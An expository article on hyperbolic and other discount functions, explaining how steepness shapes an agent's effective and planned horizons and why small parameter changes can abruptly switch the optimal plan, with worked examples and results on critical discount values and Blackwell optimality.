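# Hyperbolic discounting and abrupt changes in an agent's planning horizon

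## What does a discount function do, and what does its steepness measure?

Hyperbolic discounting is a model in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Economists and psychologists use it to describe how people and animals choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and computer scientists study it as a way for programs to weigh future rewards. The usual alternative is exponential discounting, in which each step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value.

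A discount function weights a reward by how far off it is, and one of its parameters sets how steeply the weights fall with delay. That parameter strongly influences whether an agent (a person, an animal or a program that makes choices) aims at a reward close at hand or one many steps away, and a small change in it can switch the agent from one to the other. The shape of the function also affects whether the agent keeps to its plans. An agent with hyperbolic weights may drop a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, which an agent with exponential weights does not do.

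The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model, discounted utility, in 1937. In this model, the value of consumption over time is the sum of the utilities of its periods, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate. Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility, as Fiévet (2022) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, and called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary". Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who are free to reconsider will generally not stick to the plan that looked best at the start.

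### Policy, plan and behaviour

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. One of their examples is a diner who chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. Tonight's reward depends on last night's dinner, so a good policy must consider the history.

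To compare policies, the agent works out the reward it can expect at each future step, multiplies it by the weight for that delay, and adds up the results. The delay d is the number of steps between now and the reward, so the reward of the current step has delay 0. With D(d) for the weight at delay d and r(d) for the expected reward there, the value of a policy is

V = D(0)·r(0) + D(1)·r(1) + D(2)·r(2) + …

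and the agent picks the policy with the largest V. One reason to have weights at all is that an agent with no end date could otherwise collect an infinite total, which would make many policies impossible to compare. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If someone doubles all of them, every V doubles and the ranking stays as it was, so it is harmless to set the weight of the current step to 1.

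An agent's plan is the sequence of actions it currently intends to take. In a predictable environment, the plan can be written as a string. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) does this for a simulated agent with two possible actions, so 000111 means action 0 three times, then action 1 three times.

The agent carries out only the first action of this plan before it plans again. By then every future reward is one step closer, and its weight may have changed. If the new plan continues the old one, it begins 00111. If it begins differently, the agent's intentions have changed since the previous step. The agent's behaviour consists of the first actions of these successive plans. Lattimore and Hutter call it the "mixed policy" because each action comes from the policy that is best at that step, and that policy may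 differ from step to step. Strotz drew the same thing as a curve pieced together from the opening stretches of successive consumption plans. He observed that we can know for certain from the best plan only how the person will start.

None of this depends on why later rewards count for less. In their review *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including the risk that it never comes, and "time preference" for the narrower preference for utility now over utility later. An agent that gives a reward at delay 10 a weight of one third picks the same plan today whether it does so because it is impatient or because it expects two in three such rewards never to arrive.

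### Four discount functions

Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, has the weight

D(d) = γ^d, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Lattimore and Hutter mention that the weights γ^d are right for an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at every step and does not care what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.9, that probability is one in ten. Economists more often write the weight as 1/(1+ρ)^d, where ρ is the discount rate per step, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent.

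Hyperbolic discounting has the weight

D(d) = 1/(1+κd)^p, with κ above 0.

Here κ is the steepness and p is the tail exponent. In the most common version, which Frederick and colleagues credit to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur, p equals 1. An older form, 1/d, is undefined at delay 0, and adding 1 to the denominator fixes this. The tail exponent is included partly to keep the sum of the weights finite. With p = 1, the weights shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit (for κ = 1 it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), so an endless stream of equal rewards would have infinite value. Any p above 1 makes the sum finite, and a p only slightly above 1 hardly changes the weights at ordinary delays. Lattimore and Hutter call this exponent β, but it is unrelated to the β in the next function.

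Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

so that the current step has weight 1 and every later delay d has weight βδ^d. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to model altruism between generations. In 1997 David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future preferences, because it imitates the main feature of a hyperbola and is nearly as easy to handle as an exponential. The present-bias parameter β marks down everything that is not immediate, by the same proportion, while δ works like an ordinary discount factor. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, values that Laibson used for a graph, the weights begin 1, 0.594, 0.588. Waiting one step costs 41 percent of the value and each step after that costs 1 percent. If β is 1, only exponential discounting is left.

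Power discounting has the weight

t^(−p), with p above 1,

where t is the calendar step, counted from the start of the agent's life. This weight belongs to a date, whereas hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights belong to a delay. Strotz explained the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. A person may give it a certain weight because the day is so many weeks away, and that weight will probably rise as the day approaches. Or the person may give it extra weight because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August.

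Exponential discounting ranks rewards the same way whether the weights depend on a reward's date or on its delay from the current step. At step k, the date-based weight γ^t equals γ^k times the delay-based weight γ^(t−k). The factor γ^k is the same for all rewards, so it cancels when they are compared.

The table gives the weights for one exponential function and two hyperbolic ones with p = 1.

| Delay d | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, κ = 0.25 | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 |
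|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.020 |

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, or receive 1 after one step and 9 after five. The first plan is worth 4 under all three functions. The second is worth 0.9 + 5.3 = 6.2 with γ = 0.9 and 0.8 + 4.0 = 4.8 with κ = 0.25, so an agent with either function waits. With κ = 1, the second plan is worth only 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, so the agent takes the 4.

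### Steepness and the ratio of neighbouring weights

κ is easiest to understand through the ratio of the weight at one delay to the weight at the delay before it. This ratio is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one more step of waiting. Under exponential discounting, it is always γ. With γ = 0.9, an extra step reduces the value by a tenth, whether the reward is due now or in fifty steps.

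Under hyperbolic discounting with p = 1, the ratio between delays d and d + 1 is

(1+κd) / (1+κ(d+1)),

which starts at 1/(1+κ) and climbs towards 1 as the delay grows. For κ = 1 it is 0.50 at the first step, 0.67 at the second, 0.92 between delays 10 and 11, and 0.98 between delays 50 and 51. The agent is impatient about the near future and patient about the far future.

The discount rate per step shows the same pattern. It is the proportional increase in reward that would just make up for one more step of waiting. For a hyperbolic agent, the rate at delay d is κ/(1+κd), which equals κ at delay 0, so steepness is the discount rate on the first step. An agent with κ = 1 wants 100 percent more to give up a reward now for one at the next step, but only 9 percent more to put off a reward that is already ten steps away. For κ = 0.25, the figures are 25 percent and 7 percent. Because the required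 increase depends on the delay, the agent can prefer one reward when both are far away and the other when they are close, which is known as preference reversal.

Discount functions can also be compared by how long their weights take to halve. A hyperbolic weight falls to one half at a delay of 1/κ, which is 4 steps for κ = 0.25. The next halving takes 8 more steps, and the one after that takes 16. An exponential weight with γ = 0.9 takes 6.6 steps to halve at any delay.

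A larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted, while a larger γ makes it more far-sighted. This holds for every pair of delays. For example, with hyperbolic weights, a reward at delay 5 has 56 percent of the weight of a reward at delay 1 when κ = 0.25, and 33 percent when κ = 1. With exponential weights, it has 41 percent when γ = 0.8 and 66 percent when γ = 0.9. There is no discounting when κ = 0 or γ = 1.

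Even so, a very large κ and a very small γ have different effects. An agent with γ = 0.001 loses 99.9 percent of the value at every step. An agent with κ = 1000 loses about as much on the first step, but only 9 percent between delays 10 and 11. When p = 1, that later loss cannot exceed one eleventh for any κ. For hyperbolic agents, steepness mainly affects the comparison between now and later, and has little effect on comparisons between two distant rewards. The two hyperbolic agents in the table have ratios of 0.80 and 0.50 at the first step, but both have a ratio of about 0.98 at delay 50.

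The tail exponent p determines how quickly the weight falls at long delays. Once κd is much larger than 1, doubling the delay divides the weight by about 2^p, whatever the value of κ. Like a larger κ, a larger p makes the agent more short-sighted, but only the effect of p persists at long delays.

The numbers used to measure steepness also depend on the unit of time. A κ of 0.25 per day gives the same function as a κ of 1.75 per week, so a value of κ means little without the length of a time step. Likewise, a γ of 0.9 per day is equivalent to about 0.48 per week.

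The quasi-hyperbolic function puts the whole change in patience into a single step. It is multiplied by βδ between delays 0 and 1 and by δ at each later step. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) used an example in which the first step removes about half of the value and each later step removes 5 percent of what remains. This function is cruder than a hyperbola because the agent is exactly as patient about the step from delay 1 to delay 2 as about any later step.

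In power discounting, patience grows with both the agent's age and the delay. At calendar step t, dividing all the weights by the current step's weight gives 1/(1+d/t)^p, a hyperbolic function with steepness 1/t. When p is close to 1, the agent's weights nearly match the κ = 1 column at its first step and the κ = 0.25 column at its fourth. Lamont and colleagues describe this as a growing effective horizon, meaning that the delay beyond which rewards hardly count keeps increasing.

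Whether a hyperbolic agent gives a reward more or less weight than an exponential one depends on the delay. The weights for κ = 0.25 are lower than those for γ = 0.9 up to delay 14 and higher from delay 15 onwards. For κ = 1, they are higher from delay 34 onwards. By delay 50, even the κ = 1 agent gives a reward almost four times the weight that the exponential agent does, although it looks by far the most short-sighted of the three in the upper rows of the table.

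## How far ahead does a discounting agent plan?

The word "horizon" can refer to three different things. The effective horizon is the delay beyond which the remaining discount weight is a negligible share of the total. The search depth is the number of steps the planning algorithm looks ahead. The planned horizon is the delay until the main reward the agent aims for in its chosen plan.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 searches 10 steps ahead and currently intends to collect a reward three steps away. Its search depth is 10 and its planned horizon is 3. If 5 percent counts as a negligible share, its effective horizon is 29.

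The search depth puts a hard limit on the planned horizon, because the algorithm cannot plan for a reward beyond the reach of its search. This agent ignores a reward of 1,000 at delay 12, although it would be worth 282 today. The effective horizon is a softer limit. With a deeper search, the same agent might pursue a reward of 1,000 at delay 40, well past its effective horizon, because even at a weight of 0.015 it is worth about 15 today. Distant rewards are sure to be unimportant only if they cannot be much larger than near ones. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) uses rewards between 0 and 1, so everything beyond the effective horizon can add only a small share of the highest value the agent could obtain.

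Planning algorithms limit their search depth, the number of steps they look ahead, because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With two actions available at each step, there are 1,024 plans of 10 steps and more than a million of 20. Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimate the value of the resulting position. Lamont and colleagues gave their simulated agent a search depth of 10 steps for exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 for power discounting. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) treats such a cut-off as a discount function, with a weight of 1 at every delay below the cut-off and 0 at the cut-off and beyond. Hutter points out that a cut-off moving along with the agent can itself make the agent change its plan.

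### Calculating the effective horizon

Hutter places the effective horizon where half of the weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from 2016, allows any share ε; *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the smallest H for which

D(H) + D(H+1) + … ≤ ε · (D(0) + D(1) + …).

For exponential discounting, the weights from delay H onwards add up to γ^H/(1−γ), and all the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ). The share that remains is therefore γ^H. Setting it equal to ε and taking logarithms gives

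H = ln ε / ln γ.

The discount weight γ^t falls to a threshold ε at t = ln ε / ln γ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 28.4, so the effective horizon is 29 steps. Many researchers use the simpler formula 1/(1−γ), which gives 10 steps for the same agent. A reward 10 steps away still has 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

The hyperbolic weights have no such simple sum, but an integral approximates it well when κ is small. For p above 1, the area under 1/(1+κx)^p from H onwards, divided by the whole area, is (1+κH)^(−(p−1)). Setting this equal to ε gives

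H = (ε^(−1/(p−1)) − 1) / κ.

With p = 2 and ε = 0.05, the integral gives an effective horizon of 19/κ, which is 19 steps for κ = 1 and 76 steps for κ = 0.25. Adding up the actual weights gives 12 and 67 steps. The integral overstates the horizon because it undercounts the large weights of the first few steps. For κ = 0.01, the error is small, with 1,900 steps from the integral and 1,891 from the sum.

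According to this formula, halving κ doubles the effective horizon. The tail exponent p has a much stronger effect. For κ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 3.5 steps with p = 3, 19 with p = 2, 399 with p = 1.5 and more than ten trillion with p = 1.1. Setting p slightly above 1 therefore makes the sum finite, but the effective horizon is then far too long to be useful for describing how the agent plans.

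The following table gives effective horizons from the actual sums.

| Discount function | Half the weight remains | 5 percent remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 29 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 299 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 69 | 298 |
| Hyperbolic, p = 2, κ = 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Hyperbolic, p = 2, κ = 0.25 | 4 | 67 |

Which agent looks further ahead can depend on ε. The exponential agent with γ = 0.9 has a longer effective horizon than the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.25 if half the weight may remain beyond the horizon, but a much shorter one if only 5 percent may. The effective horizon also barely reflects present bias. The quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts steeply at the first step, yet its effective horizon is within a step of that of an exponential agent with γ = 0.99, because nearly all of its weight lies in the future and β scales all future weights equally.

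For power discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an approximate effective horizon of (ε^(−1/(p−1)) − 1)·t at calendar step t. This is the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1/t, so the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. With p = 2 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is about 190 steps at step 10 and 1,900 at step 100. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and suggests that people of age k perhaps do not usually plan more than k years ahead. By contrast, if the effective horizon is defined as the point where half the weight remains, it shrinks by half a step with every step lived for an agent with a fixed, known lifetime and no other discounting.

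Any fixed effective horizon is too short for some tasks. Hutter remarks that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A fixed horizon can also limit learning, for example when an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Lattimore and Hutter explain that with exponential discounting, the agent has no reason to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefit of knowing more would come too late to affect its choices. It can therefore settle permanently on an inferior machine.

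### When the weights have no finite sum

The most common hyperbolic function, with p = 1, has no finite effective horizon, because for every κ the weights beyond any given step add up to infinity. For κ = 1, the weights of the first 100 steps add up to about 5.2, the next 9,900 steps add 4.6, and the next 990,000 add another 4.6.

Something else must then keep the agent's calculations finite, such as a restriction on the environment. Lattimore and Hutter allow only environments in which the discounted reward remaining after step t approaches zero as t grows, whatever policy the agent follows. A task that ends on a known date meets this condition, as does one whose rewards shrink quickly enough.

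The other option is a finite search depth, which in effect sets all later weights to zero. The effective horizon then depends mostly on the search depth. For κ = 1 and ε = 0.05, it is 78 steps if the search covers 100 steps and 688 if it covers 1,000. Because two programs with the same κ can plan over such different distances, a report of such an agent's behaviour should give both κ and the search depth.

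### Shorter horizons for inaccurate models

If an agent knows its environment exactly, the only drawback of planning with the discount factor used to judge its performance is the computing time. Most agents, however, have to estimate how their environment works from limited experience. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that such an agent can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor, even when its performance is judged with the larger one.

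They separate the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, which defines good performance, from the discount factor γ that the agent uses to plan. The agent estimates a model from data, treats it as correct and finds the best policy for γ. The planning loss is the value that this policy gives up in the real environment, compared with the best possible policy and measured with γ_eval. (Where a policy's loss depends on the starting state, the largest loss counts.)

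The explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the model's errors about what happens next are harmless. As γ grows, more policies could be optimal, so a poor policy is more likely to look best because of a quirk in the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards, the set of policies that could be optimal in some environment never shrinks as γ rises. At γ = 0, the set contains just one policy if no two actions tie for the best immediate reward in any state. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the same top reward.

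When the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R, the planning loss is at most

R·[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²]·√(ln(2SAΠ/q) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − q. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, Π the number of policies that could be optimal, and n the number of times the agent has observed the result of each action in each state. The first part is the cost of short-sightedness. With γ_eval = 0.99, it falls from 90R at γ = 0.9 to zero at γ = 0.99. The second part is the cost of an inaccurate model. Its factor 1/(1−γ)² grows from 100 to 10,000 over the same range, but four times as much data halves this part for any given γ. The best compromise therefore moves towards a larger γ as data accumulate.

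This bound is very loose, because with γ_eval = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100R, so a bound of 90R or more rules out little. It explains the direction of the effect, but the evidence that the effect matters in practice comes from experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions to learn from. With γ_eval = 0.99, the best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 sequences it averaged well below 0.99.

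They found the same pattern for search depth in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The planner had a correct model but could sample only some of the possible futures. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect while showing that lowering the discount factor is a crude way to achieve it. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) studies temporal-difference learning, which improves each value estimate by comparing it with the next one. The paper proves that lowering γ in this method is equivalent to keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. In its experiments, the lower γ helped most when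 data were scarce and evenly spread over the states. In small problems, an ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well.

The need for evenly spread data is a serious limitation. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, proved that planning with a lower discount factor leads to the same policy as keeping the original factor and blending every estimated transition with one fixed distribution over next states. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the fixed distribution a weight of one eleventh in the blend. This is like adding 100 imaginary observations for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times, but only one for an action it has tried 10 times. The correction therefore adds the most imaginary data where the agent has the most real data and needs correction least. Rathnam and colleagues recommend setting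 the strength of the correction separately for each state and action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already varied the planning distance by state, with shorter plans where the model's errors build up faster.

The trade-off also appears in recent systems that learn a model and plan with it. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test on four control tasks that changed only the search depth and kept the learned models fixed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the usual depth of 6. But an agent with a short horizon can't plan for a reward that lies beyond it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) argues that lowering the discount factor is not feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards,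 such as reaching a distant goal.

These discounting results all concern exponential weights. For a hyperbolic agent with p = 1, raising κ is a poor substitute for lowering γ, because it leaves the agent almost as patient as before about distant steps. Reducing the search depth would more directly keep unreliable predictions out of its plans.

### From the effective horizon to the plan

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of possibly optimal policies appears to grow gradually with γ, rather than in sudden jumps, which Jiang and colleagues had not established. But that number covers all the environments an agent might face. In any one environment, the agent follows the same plan until another becomes better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple fork in which the best branch changes at γ = 0.5,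 even though the weights change smoothly there. Changing the steepness κ works the same way. With p = 2, raising κ by 1 percent shortens the effective horizon by about 1 percent, but the planned horizon may stay the same or change by many steps at once.

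## Why can a small change in steepness replace the whole plan?

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or wait three steps for a reward of 10, and there are no other rewards. Taking the 4 is worth 4 at any steepness κ. For a hyperbolic agent, waiting is worth 10/(1+3κ), which falls smoothly as κ rises and equals 4 at κ = 0.5. For an exponential agent with discount factor γ, waiting is worth 10γ³, which equals 4 when γ is the cube root of 0.4, about 0.737. At these critical values, the two plans are worth the same, and the best plan changes when κ or γ crosses its critical value.

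| κ | Value of taking 4 | Value of waiting for 10 | Value of the best plan | Planned horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 3.57 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 or 3 |
| 0.49 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 4.00 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 3 |

The value of the best plan changes continuously as κ falls. It stays at 4 until κ reaches 0.5, then starts to rise by about 0.05 for each further drop of 0.01, so its graph has a kink at 0.5. The planned horizon, however, jumps there from 0 to 3, skipping 1 and 2 because no reward is one or two steps away.

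For a reward a now and a larger reward b after d steps, the critical values are

κ = (b/a − 1)/d and γ = (a/b)^(1/d).

The planned horizon jumps by d steps, regardless of how much κ changes. If the later reward is 100 after 48 steps, the critical steepness is again 0.5, but the horizon now jumps by 48 steps. Lamont and colleagues' simulated agent faced this kind of choice, with the larger reward at the end of a six-step loop.

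Some choices have no critical steepness under hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic agent with p = 1 always prefers a reward of 10 after two steps to a reward of 4 after one, because the weight at delay 2 is more than half the weight at delay 1 for every κ. An exponential agent switches to the smaller reward when γ falls below 0.4.

### Why there are only finitely many critical values

Real choices involve more than two plans, and a plan can bring many rewards. Even so, if an agent discounts exponentially and its environment has finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is stationary, which means that it always picks the same action in the same state.

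Under a stationary policy, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, a policy that alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0 is worth 1/(1−γ²) from the first state. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that this step is the core of the classical proof that some policy stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

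There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many starting states, so policies cross at only finitely many values of γ. These values split the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals. Within each interval, no pair of policies changes order, so the set of optimal policies stays the same.

Feinberg and He (2026) call the boundaries between these intervals irregular points in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. At an irregular point, the optimal policies from both sides are equally good, as in the row for κ = 0.50 above. They also prove that the value of the best policy is Lipschitz continuous in γ, so it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in γ. That multiple grows as γ approaches 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.901 changes the best value by at most about 0.1, even if every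 action in the policy changes.

The number of intervals depends on how often policies can change rank as discounting gets steeper. Turner (2022) shows in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that two policies can change rank at most 2n − 1 times in an environment with n states, and conjectures that the true limit is n − 1. A result in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) implies the n − 1 limit for policies that differ in a single state.

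The argument depends on having only finitely many policies to compare. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe a case where this condition fails. Their agent takes risk into account when judging an uncertain total, whereas the agents considered so far use only the average. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and the agent's sensitivity to risk shrinks with them, so the best action in a state can depend on when the agent gets there. The best policy is therefore usually non-stationary, and there are infinitely many non-stationary policies.

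A hyperbolic agent has the same difficulty. Because it is more patient about distant steps, it may now intend to take one action if it reaches a state at delay 1 and another if it reaches the same state at delay 10. A finite search depth removes the difficulty. If the agent looks at N steps, from delay 0 to delay N − 1, it has finitely many plans, and with p = 1 each is worth

r(0) + r(1)/(1+κ) + r(2)/(1+2κ) + … + r(N−1)/(1+(N−1)κ).

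Multiplying the difference in value between two plans by (1+κ)(1+2κ)…(1+(N−1)κ) gives a polynomial in κ of degree at most N − 1. The multiplier is always positive, so the sign of the difference does not change. Two plans that are not always equal in value can therefore tie at no more than N − 1 values of κ, which is nine for a search depth of 10. The range of κ splits into finitely many intervals, just as the range of γ does. A similar count limits how many distinct paths a present-biased agent can take through a network of tasks as β varies.

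The rewards themselves often give a lower limit. Subtract one plan's rewards from the other's, step by step, and count how often the sign of the difference changes along the way. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of critical values of γ cannot exceed this count. The same limit holds for κ, because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential weights,

1/(1+κd) = ∫ e^(−s) · (e^(−κs))^d ds, with s running from 0 to infinity,

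and this kind of averaging never adds a crossing. When each plan brings a single positive reward, the sign changes at most once, so there is at most one critical value. Once the agent has become patient enough to wait, it will not change back at a still lower steepness.

### Returning to an earlier plan

With more than one reward per plan, an agent can return to a plan that it had dropped. Compare a stream of rewards (3, 0, 8), which brings 3 now and 8 after two steps, with the stream (0, 10, 0), which brings 10 after one step. Under exponential discounting, the first stream's lead is

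3 − 10γ + 8γ² = (1 − 2γ)(3 − 4γ).

The agent picks the first stream when it is very impatient (γ below 0.5), the second when it is moderately patient (γ between 0.5 and 0.75), and the first again when it is very patient (γ above 0.75).

The first stream wins at low γ because of the 3 and at high γ because of the 8. The switches depend on the average delay of each stream's rewards, weighted by their discounted values. At γ = 0.5, both streams are worth 5, but the average delay is 0.8 steps for the first and 1 step for the second, so an agent that grows slightly more patient moves to the second. At γ = 0.75, both are worth 7.5, but the average delay of the first has risen to 1.2 steps, so the agent moves back. When plans have positive rewards, increasing γ never makes the agent switch to a plan with a shorter average delay at the γ where the switch occurs, even if the agent is returning to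 a plan it followed before.

Hyperbolic weights give a different result for the same two streams. The first is worth 3 + 8/(1+2κ) and the second 10/(1+κ). Multiplying the difference by (1+κ)(1+2κ) leaves

6κ² − 3κ + 1,

which is positive for every κ, since its lowest value is 0.625, at κ = 0.25. The first stream always wins. The second beats it only for exponential agents in a limited range, and by at most 0.125, and this small advantage disappears when the hyperbolic weights average over many values of γ.

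Hyperbolic agents can still switch back and forth between other plans. For the streams (1, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 0), the same calculation gives 2κ² − 3κ + 1 = (1 − 2κ)(1 − κ). The second stream is worth more when κ is between 0.5 and 1, and the first is worth more when κ is below 0.5 or above 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the number of times the best policy changes as the discount factor γ varies has no upper limit as environments grow. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct an environment with only two policies in which the best policy changes at exactly those values. One policy collects a reward of 1 and stops. The other passes through a chain of states whose rewards make its value a polynomial in γ. They choose these rewards so that the polynomial equals 1 at each selected discount factor and 0.9 at γ = 0.

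Rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 along the chain produce switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the values of the two policies never differ by more than half a percent, so an agent that estimated its rewards with an error of a few percent could not locate these switches reliably.

### Which environments allow the best action to change?

In some environments, the discount factor γ doesn't affect which plan is best. If the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in one step, it should go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there, whatever γ is. Turner proves a theorem that identifies the deterministic environments in which the discount factor can matter, assuming each state has a fixed reward that the agent collects on each visit.

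According to the theorem, some choice of rewards makes the best action at a starting state change with γ exactly when the environment contains the following arrangement. From the start, the agent can move to a state A or a state B. From B, it can move in one step to a state C that is not one step away from A. At least one of these conditions also holds:

- the agent cannot move from the start to C in one step;
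- the agent can neither stay at A nor move from A to B in one step.

Suppose A has a higher reward than B, so a very impatient agent goes to A. A more patient agent has a reason to accept the lower reward at B only if B gives it access to something that A does not.

The two extra conditions rule out cases in which going through B is never worthwhile. Suppose the agent could move straight from the start to C and could also stay at A. The route through B could be the best at some γ only if it were at least as good as collecting A's reward at every step forever. Its value per step would then be at least A's reward, which is more than B's, so visiting B would lower the route's value and the agent would do better to go straight to C. The reasoning is similar if the agent can move from A to B. It could then collect A's reward first and follow the route through B one step later, so going directly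 to B could be best only if the delay lost at least as much value as A's reward added. In that case, going straight to C would again be better.

When the arrangement exists, suitable rewards are easy to find. If C is more than one step from the start, Turner gives A a reward of 0.1, C a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The agent switches from A to B at γ = 0.1 if A leads to no further reward, and Turner shows that it switches by about 0.115 even under the assumptions most favourable to A. If the second condition holds instead, he uses rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.9 for A, B and C. By choosing B, the agent gives up only 0.01 at the first step and collects 0.9 at the next, while an agent at A cannot collect A's reward again straight away. The switch therefore comes at a γ of about 0.011.

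The theorem shows only that some rewards produce a change, and many do not. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment, the best policy never changes if only one state has a reward, because the shortest route to that state is best at every γ. This can fail when outcomes are random. His counterexample includes an action that reaches the rewarded state only half the time, and the best policy changes at γ = 0.5. The change occurs at this value whenever an agent must choose between a 50% chance of reaching a reward and a certain route that takes one step longer.

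A change of plan also requires some states to be worth more than others. Feinberg and He show that at an irregular point, the best achievable value cannot be the same from every starting state. If it were, actions would differ only in their immediate reward, and patience would not affect which action is best.

### The last change: the Blackwell threshold

There are finitely many critical values of γ, all below 1, so one of them is the largest. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite environment has such a policy. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Above this threshold, the optimal policies stay the same as the agent becomes more patient.

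The threshold can be higher than the last point at which the agent has to switch. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions. The first is worth 1 at every γ. The second is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only between γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. The third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75. The first action is optimal from 0.5 onwards, but at 0.75 the third is equally good. The threshold is therefore 0.75, because a program that solved the problem at that value might return the third action, which is not Blackwell optimal.

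A known threshold would be useful because Blackwell-optimal policies also earn the highest average reward per step in the long run. A program could find such a policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any γ above the threshold. But no single γ is high enough for all environments. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 0.999 now and 1 at the next step prefers to wait only if γ is above 0.999. Raising the immediate reward closer to 1 moves this threshold closer to 1 as well, with no upper limit below 1.

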